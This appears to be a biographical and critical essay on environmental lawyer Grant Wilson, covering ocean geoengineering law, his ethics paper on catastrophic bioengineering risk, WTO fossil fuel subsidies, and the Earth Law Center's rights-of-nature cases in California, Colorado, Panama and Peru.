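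Regulators can judge research proposals using a non-binding Assessment Framework, which *International Governance of Ocean Iron Fertilization Research* applies to a set of newly proposed iron trials. According to Ocean Visions' *Rethinking the London Convention and Protocol Governance of mCDR*, members of the dumping treaties have also begun to consider other techniques, such as making seawater more alkaline, sinking biomass and brightening clouds. Progress is slow, and some countries are acting on their own. Plan Sea, a podcast on ocean interventions, discusses German legislation that would permit research on several methods of removing carbon dioxide. A separate UN agreement on life in the high seas, in force since January 2026, requires states to assess the environmental effects of many activities planned there.

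The most important recent ruling is the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's advisory opinion of 21 May 2024, which is influential but not binding. The tribunal found that greenhouse gas emissions are marine pollution and that Article 194 obliges states to reduce them. This does not necessarily favour techniques that take carbon dioxide out of the air, because the tribunal added that marine geoengineering would breach Article 195 if it transformed one type of pollution into another. Wilson had used the same rule against Corexit.

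This gives his literal reading of Article 195 some support, but the same problem remains. If carbon dioxide is pollution, almost any method of storing it in the sea could count as transforming pollution, and the tribunal did not explain which methods would. Aaron Baum (2025), in *The International Law of Geoengineering*, notes that the tribunal also did not specify how states should cut emissions, and he considers the law on ocean geoengineering underdeveloped.

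### The ethics of dual-use bioengineering

Wilson's 2013 paper with Seth Baum, *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering*, is mostly moral philosophy. It covers dual-use research, which can do good as well as harm. Baum and Wilson argue that everyone who does or regulates bioengineering should make preventing a global catastrophe their top priority. The benefits they hoped for included engineered algae that absorb carbon dioxide and produce fuel. The paper began as a conference talk and appeared in the journal *Ethics in Biology, Engineering and Medicine*.

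Baum and Wilson make a consequentialist argument, which judges actions by their results. They measure a risk by multiplying its probability by the harm it would do. They argue that a life matters equally wherever and whenever it is lived. If someone had to make decisions for society without knowing which member of it she would be, they say, she would have no reason to favour one place or century over another. If that is right, the loss from a catastrophe that ended civilisation would include all the future generations it prevented as well as the people it killed. Baum and Wilson estimate that life on Earth could last another five billion years (many scientists expect closer to one billion), and that life could continue far longer if people settle other worlds. Even a small reduction in the probability of such a catastrophe would therefore be very valuable.

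Baum and Wilson considered ethical views that might not oppose human extinction. Someone who cared only about reducing suffering might welcome it, since it would end all pain. The two replied that few of us would give up a good life now to avoid a brief moment of suffering. Someone who valued ecosystems for their own sake might not mind a pandemic that killed every human and left other species alone. Baum and Wilson answered that only humans can carry life beyond the Earth, so anyone who wants ecosystems to flourish for as long as possible should want civilisation to survive. This will not persuade people who care about existing forests and oceans and see no need for new ones on other planets.

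The objection I find most damaging is one they did not answer.

Many philosophers hold that a person who never comes into existence has lost nothing. Imagining a decision-maker who could turn out to be any member of society does not settle this, because she is certain to exist. If future generations are not counted, a catastrophe that killed billions would still be terrible, but it would no longer outweigh everything else almost automatically. Whether a malaria researcher, for example, should make preventing it their priority would depend on how likely it was and how much they could do about it, and Baum and Wilson estimated neither.

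Baum and Wilson repeated Wilson's earlier criticisms of the existing biological treaties and his call for a comprehensive regime that every country would join. If states would not yet accept a treaty, they could start with non-binding rules and make them binding later. Baum and Wilson also suggested sanctions against countries that broke the rules, an idea less developed in Wilson's earlier proposal. They admitted that an outright ban could leave dangerous technology to rogue actors, and that monitoring every researcher would require very intrusive surveillance. Such surveillance might itself lead to a catastrophe, so they ended by appealing to the conscience of scientists and their funders.

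### Fossil fuel subsidies at the World Trade Organization

Wilson also co-wrote an article on climate change with Chris Wold, a law professor at Lewis & Clark, and Sara Foroshani. The Georgetown Journal of International Law published it in 2012 as "Leveraging Climate Change Benefits Through the World Trade Organization". Lifeboat Foundation's *Grant S. Wilson, J.D* describes it as a study of the potential to challenge fossil fuel subsidies within the WTO. The idea is attractive because the WTO, unlike most environmental treaties, lets one country bring a case against another and retaliate if it wins.

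Fossil fuel subsidies are hard to challenge under WTO rules because the rules protect trade, not the climate. Unless a subsidy is tied to exports or to the use of domestic goods, a country that challenges it must show that it favours particular companies or industries and that it harms the challenger's trade interests. A tax break for oil producers might meet the first condition, but cheap petrol for every driver probably would not. Rising seas would not meet the second, because they don't count as harm to trade. Verkuijl, van Asselt and colleagues examined four support measures in G20 countries and found subsidies for consumption especially hard to litigate.

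*Fossil Fuel Subsidies and the Global Trade Regime* (2018) notes that governments have brought few official disputes over fossil fuel subsidies. One likely reason is that most countries subsidise fossil fuels themselves and would risk a case in return. Verkuijl and colleagues suggested other routes, including better reporting and a longer list of prohibited subsidies. Costa Rica, Iceland, New Zealand and Switzerland took the second route in November 2024 by signing an agreement that bans some fossil fuel subsidies.

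## What has he done at the Earth Law Center?

Wilson has spent most of his career working on the idea that a river or a forest can have legal rights. He wrote in an undated prize application, MIT Solve's *Earth Law Center*, that he entered the field in 2013. As the Center's directing attorney, he took part in a lawsuit against California's water regulator and advised a Colorado town on a rights-of-nature resolution. He now runs the organisation, but its best-known successes, in Panama and Peru, are mainly the work of his colleagues and their local partners.

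### The stream as plaintiff

The idea goes back to Christopher Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California. In his 1972 article "Should Trees Have Standing?", he proposed letting natural things such as trees and lakes sue through a human guardian. If a factory poisoned a stream, an angler with standing could recover damages only for her own loss. Under Stone's proposal, a guardian could sue for the stream's loss, and the money would go towards restoring it.

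Stone hurried to finish the article in time to influence *Sierra Club v. Morton*, a Supreme Court case about a planned Disney resort in a California valley. The Court held that the Sierra Club lacked standing, but Justice William Douglas cited Stone in his dissent. Noah Sachs, a law professor at the University of Richmond and a leading critic of the movement, tells this history in *A Wrong Turn with the Rights of Nature Movement* (Sachs, 2024). He points out that Stone wrote at length about who could sue but very little about what rights a tree would have.

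Tamaqua, a Pennsylvania borough where residents feared that someone would dump sewage sludge in old mining pits, passed the first American law of this kind in 2006. The ordinance treated "natural communities and ecosystems" as persons for enforcement purposes. By Sachs's count, at least 52 American communities and four tribal nations have now passed rights-of-nature laws.

Some of these laws give rights to a single river, and others to all of nature within a town. Some appoint a guardian, while others let any resident go to court. If a claim succeeds, a judge might order a company to stop what it is doing or to pay for restoration.

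Wilson argued for such laws in Advocate Magazine, where he wrote that the law defines nature as property and that environmental statutes limit the damage while "treating the symptoms but not the disease". A discharge permit, for example, lets a company pollute a river up to a limit. In the prize application, he called himself an "Earth lawyer" rather than an environmental lawyer.

Wilson overstates the legal position a little, since American states hold navigable waters in trust for the public. A more serious objection comes from Sachs, who argues that protecting nature mostly takes technical standards, inspections and enforcement, which judges cannot supply by deciding one lawsuit at a time. He also fears that supporters want nature's rights to replace the existing statutes. Wilson has used those statutes himself and won his clearest court victory under one.

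### California's drained rivers

In a profile, the International Rights of Nature Tribunal credits Wilson with winning lawsuits on behalf of rivers but doesn't name them. A case against California's State Water Resources Control Board at least partly fits that description.

Under the federal Clean Water Act, a state must list its impaired waters every two years, and a listing can lead to a clean-up plan. California would not list rivers as impaired just because dams and pumps had drained them. On 10 July 2017, in a letter that the state water board filed under Wilson's name, the Center asked the board to list several such rivers, including the Salinas, the Carmel and the Big Sur. The board listed none of them because of low flow, and on 1 November the Center sued, together with San Diego Coastkeeper and Los Angeles Waterkeeper.

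The board had argued that its reporting duty covered harm from pollutants, and that a lack of water is not a pollutant. It also had no agreed method for separating the effects of pumping from those of drought, according to California Water Law & Policy Reporter's *Lawsuit Seeks to have California Waterways Identified as Hydrologically Impaired* (2017).

In September 2019 the three groups announced that they had won an order requiring the board to meet its deadlines. The board's 2014 report had been more than three and a half years late. But the court dismissed their plea to count physical changes to waterways as an impairment, and Wilson said in Earth Law Center's *River Defenders Win Major Victory for California Waterways* (2019) that this disappointed him. The order was meant to provide more up-to-date information about the rivers, but it did not restore their flow. The board later combined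 its 2020 and 2022 reports into one, so it still did not produce a separate report every two years.

"Winning lawsuits on behalf of rivers" is therefore a generous description. Three organisations sued under ordinary water law. Wilson was the Center's directing attorney and its press contact for the case, though it is unclear who argued it in court. The successful claim depended on a statutory deadline, which is much more specific than most rights-of-nature laws. This supports what Wilson told Baum in 2012, that specific duties work better than vague ones.

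### Two towns in Colorado

Wilson's personal role in a rights-of-nature measure is clearest in Crestone, a Colorado town of about 150 people. After the Center spoke at a public event there in May 2018, the mayor asked three experts, including Wilson, to comment on a draft resolution, according to Earth Law Center's *Rights of Nature Takes Hold in Crestone, Colorado*. Another was Marsha Moutrie, the attorney who had led the drafting of a similar law in Santa Monica.

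The town's trustees passed the resolution unanimously on 9 July. In it, the Town of Crestone (2018) recognises that nature and all species have "intrinsic and inalienable rights". This is essentially its only legal content. It appoints no guardian and creates no specific duties, so Kauffman, Haas and colleagues (2026) class it as a declaration in *Crestone (USA) Town Resolution*. The Center hoped a binding ordinance would follow, but there is no sign that one did.

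Nederland, another small Colorado town, went a little further but later changed its mind. In 2021 its board recognised the rights of Boulder Creek. According to an interview in Rife's *One Innovative Approach to Rebalancing the Human Nature Relationship*, the Center was a partner in the rights-of-rivers programme behind the measure, though there is no sign that Wilson worked on it himself. In January 2024 the board appointed two guardians, who could write annual reports and make recommendations but could not sue. "We're not really trying to enforce anything," one of them said in Water Education Colorado's *Two Nederland residents appointed as “guardians” of Boulder Creek*.

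That spring, the group Save the World's Rivers opposed the town's application to keep its water rights for a possible dam on the creek, and mentioned the creek's rights in its case. The group's director, Gary Wockner, had been a leading campaigner for those rights. In May the board unanimously repealed both measures. The mayor, Billy Giblin, complained that others were using the measures as leverage against the town, while Wockner called the repeal punitive, as Inside Climate News' *A Town Board in Colorado Repeals Rights of Nature Resolutions* reported. The guardians owed their position to the board that was considering the dam, so they could do little once the creek's interests seemed to conflict with the town's.

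A binding law might not have lasted any longer. Sachs found that American courts had overturned every municipal rights-of-nature ordinance challenged before them. Their reasons included conflicts with state law, violations of companies' constitutional rights and vagueness. Florida and Ohio have barred the enforcement of such rights statewide. The nearest thing to a success was in Grant Township, Pennsylvania. A federal court threw out its ordinance, but the state later withdrew the permit for the fracking-waste well the township wanted to stop, because of public pressure that the ordinance may have helped create.

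### How Panama's law works

A national law avoids the problem of a higher government overriding a town. Panama passed a national rights of nature law in February 2022 with the Center's help. Callie Veelenturf, a marine biologist, proposed the law in 2020, and Juan Diego Vásquez, a congressman, introduced it that September. According to Earth Law Center's *Panama Passes National Rights of Nature law*, the Center's Latin America and ocean teams commented on the draft in 2021, and the drafters accepted every comment. Kauffman, Haas and colleagues (2026), in *Panama Rights of Nature Law of 2022*, also credit the Center with supporting the drafting, but neither account mentions Wilson.

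In *Law 287* (2022), Panama's National Assembly defined nature as a single, indivisible entity but extended its rights to every living being, element and ecosystem within it. If a mine leaked waste into a river, any person or organisation could sue under Article 5, even without owning land nearby or suffering any harm, so the rule that defeated the Sierra Club would not stop them. They could rely on Article 10, which gives nature the right to exist free from contamination and the right to timely restoration. If the law or the evidence was in doubt, Article 8 would require the judge to prefer the option least damaging to nature. Under Article 14, the state would then have to guarantee the river's restoration, whether or not the company could pay, and could seek to recover the cost from the company.

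Article 8 also contains the weak form of the precautionary principle, but the duty to resolve doubts in nature's favour is closer to the stronger form Wilson wanted in his treaty.

It is much harder to say what would violate the law. Article 13 lets the state authorise sustainable use of nature, so ordinary farming and fishing are presumably legal. But the law sets no figure for how much waste is too much or how many trees a company may fell. Sachs makes this complaint only about American ordinances, whose rights to "exist" and "flourish" give people little idea of how to comply, but Panama's law clearly has the same problem.

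Sachs and Wilson were both due to speak on a panel about the future of these rights at George Washington University's *Earth Law Symposium* in September 2023. One could reply to Sachs that freedom of speech is also a broad right, and courts have worked out its meaning over time. But this took American courts many decades, and a farmer or a mining company needs to know the rules now.

Article 5 is open to a different objection. In *Rights of Nature*, an article for the conservative magazine National Review, Smith (2026) warned that letting anyone sue could turn routine development into endless litigation and reduce jobs and investment. He also feared that important economic decisions would pass from elected lawmakers to specialist lawyers and bureaucrats. In *Anti-Democratic Rights of Nature*, Sachs (2024) similarly argues that these rights would constrain democratic institutions. This argument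 resembles Lerner's objection to global regulators, and is strongest where a right is so vague that judges have to decide what it means.

Smith's warning about litigation is reasonable in Panama, where a business could sue a competitor in nature's name just to delay it. But plaintiffs can lose these suits, and courts can dismiss weak ones. The warning has less support in the United States, where Sachs himself found that no court had used a municipal rights-of-nature law to stop a defendant's activities or award damages.

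### The copper mine

The most prominent case involving Law 287 concerned Cobre Panamá, an open-pit copper mine run by the Canadian company First Quantum. In October 2023 Panama approved a new 20-year contract for the mine, and weeks of mass protests followed. On 27 November the Supreme Court ruled the law approving the contract unconstitutional.

The Center presented this as a landmark for its movement. The court cited Law 287 among its reasons and held that the government must consider "the highest interest of Nature", according to Earth Law Center's *Panama's Supreme Court Upholds Rights of Nature* (2023). But the court also found that the contract violated 25 articles of the constitution, including protections for life and health, according to International IDEA's *Supreme Court strikes down controversial mining contract* (2023). Law 287 is an ordinary statute, like the law that approved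 the contract, so the constitution must have been decisive. Law 287 probably strengthened the judges' reasoning without changing the result.

The mine closed, but it may reopen. In September 2026 a ministerial committee recommended negotiating a restart to pay for the mine's eventual closure (Jamasmie 2026, *Panama panel backs path to Cobre Panama restart*). On 23 November the government said that First Quantum had accepted its conditions for talks and that no decision on the mine's future was imminent (Rajagopal and Moreno 2026, *Panama says First Quantum accepts conditions for talks on reopening Cobre Panama*).

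Panama also built on the law in March 2023, when it passed a statute giving sea turtles the right to live and move freely in a healthy environment. In January 2024 an environmental group relied on Law 287 when it sued to annul the government's approval of a highway's environmental study.

Some scholars doubt that such laws do much for nature itself. Eduardo Peñalver and Laura Spitz thought they would "probably not" produce better environmental results, in the words of Legal Planet's *Will Rights of Nature Save The World?* (2022). In *Where Nature's Rights Go Wrong*, Guim and Livermore (2021) doubted that they would change much, even though Ecuador had put rights of nature in its constitution in 2008.

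The best evidence on the other side also comes from Ecuador, where the Constitutional Court stopped mining in Los Cedros, a protected cloud forest, in late 2021 because it violated the rights of nature. The Center had filed a brief in that case, prepared by its forest expert Carla Cardenas. The strength of these laws seems to depend heavily on where lawmakers put them, because a constitutional right can override a mining permit and a town's resolution cannot.

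### A river and its bees in Peru

In Peru the Center has supported campaigns led by Indigenous groups and scientists. In 2021 a federation of Kukama women sued the government and the state oil company, Petroperú, over repeated oil spills affecting the Marañón River. In March 2024 a court recognised the river's rights to exist, to flow and to be free from contamination, and named the Kukama people as its guardians, according to Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Peru court case*. Petroperú and several government bodies appealed, but a higher court in Loreto upheld the ruling in October 2024.

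The Center supplied legal support, including a friend-of-the-court brief, *Los Derechos del Río Marañón*, by Prieto Figelist, Ruiz Cruz and Aguirre (2023). Wilson did not co-write it. The choice of guardians was better than Nederland's, because the Kukama live off the river and are independent of the company that spilled the oil. But they still need the state to carry out the judgment, and it is unclear whether the ruling has reduced the spills.

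In October 2025 the Peruvian municipality of Satipo became the first government to recognise the rights of an insect. Its ordinance gives Amazonian stingless bees the right to exist and to maintain healthy populations, among other rights. Nauta passed a similar ordinance in December. Rosa Vásquez Espinoza, the founder of Amazon Research Internacional, led the campaign, and the Center helped to write the declaration behind both laws.

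Amazon Research Internacional explains in *Rights of Nature* that it is still working on a plan to implement them. A municipality might be able to limit local pollution or land clearing, but it can do almost nothing about climate change, which the Nauta ordinance lists among the threats to the bees.

### Running the Center and teaching its ideas

Wilson's prize application helps explain why other people's names are on much of the Center's work. He wrote that fundraising had once fallen so low that "death with dignity" became an option for the organisation. He and his colleagues found new funders, and the paid staff grew from a few people to eight. He then began to share power with "co-directors", who ran their own programmes on Latin America, the ocean and other subjects.

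In the same application, Wilson proposed a website where a legislator could answer a few questions and download a customised law, "like LegalZoom for the planet". He hoped that governments would pass more than 30 laws based on its templates within three years. In 2022 he announced an online Earth Law Portal in *Launch of Earth Law Portal to Transform Ideas to Action* (Wilson), but it is unclear whether the Center came close to that target. Templates would make such laws cheaper to draft, but any vague wording in a template would be repeated in every law that used it.

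His most lasting contribution may be the coursebook *Earth Law: Emerging Ecocentric Law*. The Center calls Wilson a co-lead editor, but BC Law Magazine's *Voice for the Earth* gives the leading role to Anthony Zelle, a former business litigator, and lists Wilson, Rachelle Adam and Herman Greene as co-editors. Zelle and the Center have used the book in online summer courses, which more than 400 people from over 50 countries have taken since 2020. They planned a second edition for 2026. Sachs cites the book as evidence that the movement wants to change all of law and government, not just environmental law.

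Wilson is also a "legal expert" for the International Rights of Nature Tribunal. The Global Alliance for the Rights of Nature, a network of campaigners, hosts the tribunal, which is not a court, and no government has to obey its findings. The Center and a partner, Earth Thrive, presented a case there about small hydroelectric dams on Balkan rivers. The tribunal concluded that the dam operators and the Serbian state were jointly responsible for ecocide, the mass destruction of ecosystems. As Rife describes it, the Center then sought practical reforms from Serbia, other Balkan countries and the European Union, which can change the rules.

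The Center's newest programme offers free legal advice to past winners of the Goldman Environmental Prize, an award for grassroots environmental activists. Earth Law Center (2026) announced the partnership on 3 December 2026. The first group has 11 winners from ten countries, including Peru, Ecuador and Albania. The Center's lawyers will help them assess possible legal action and new legislation, with a focus on the rights of nature.
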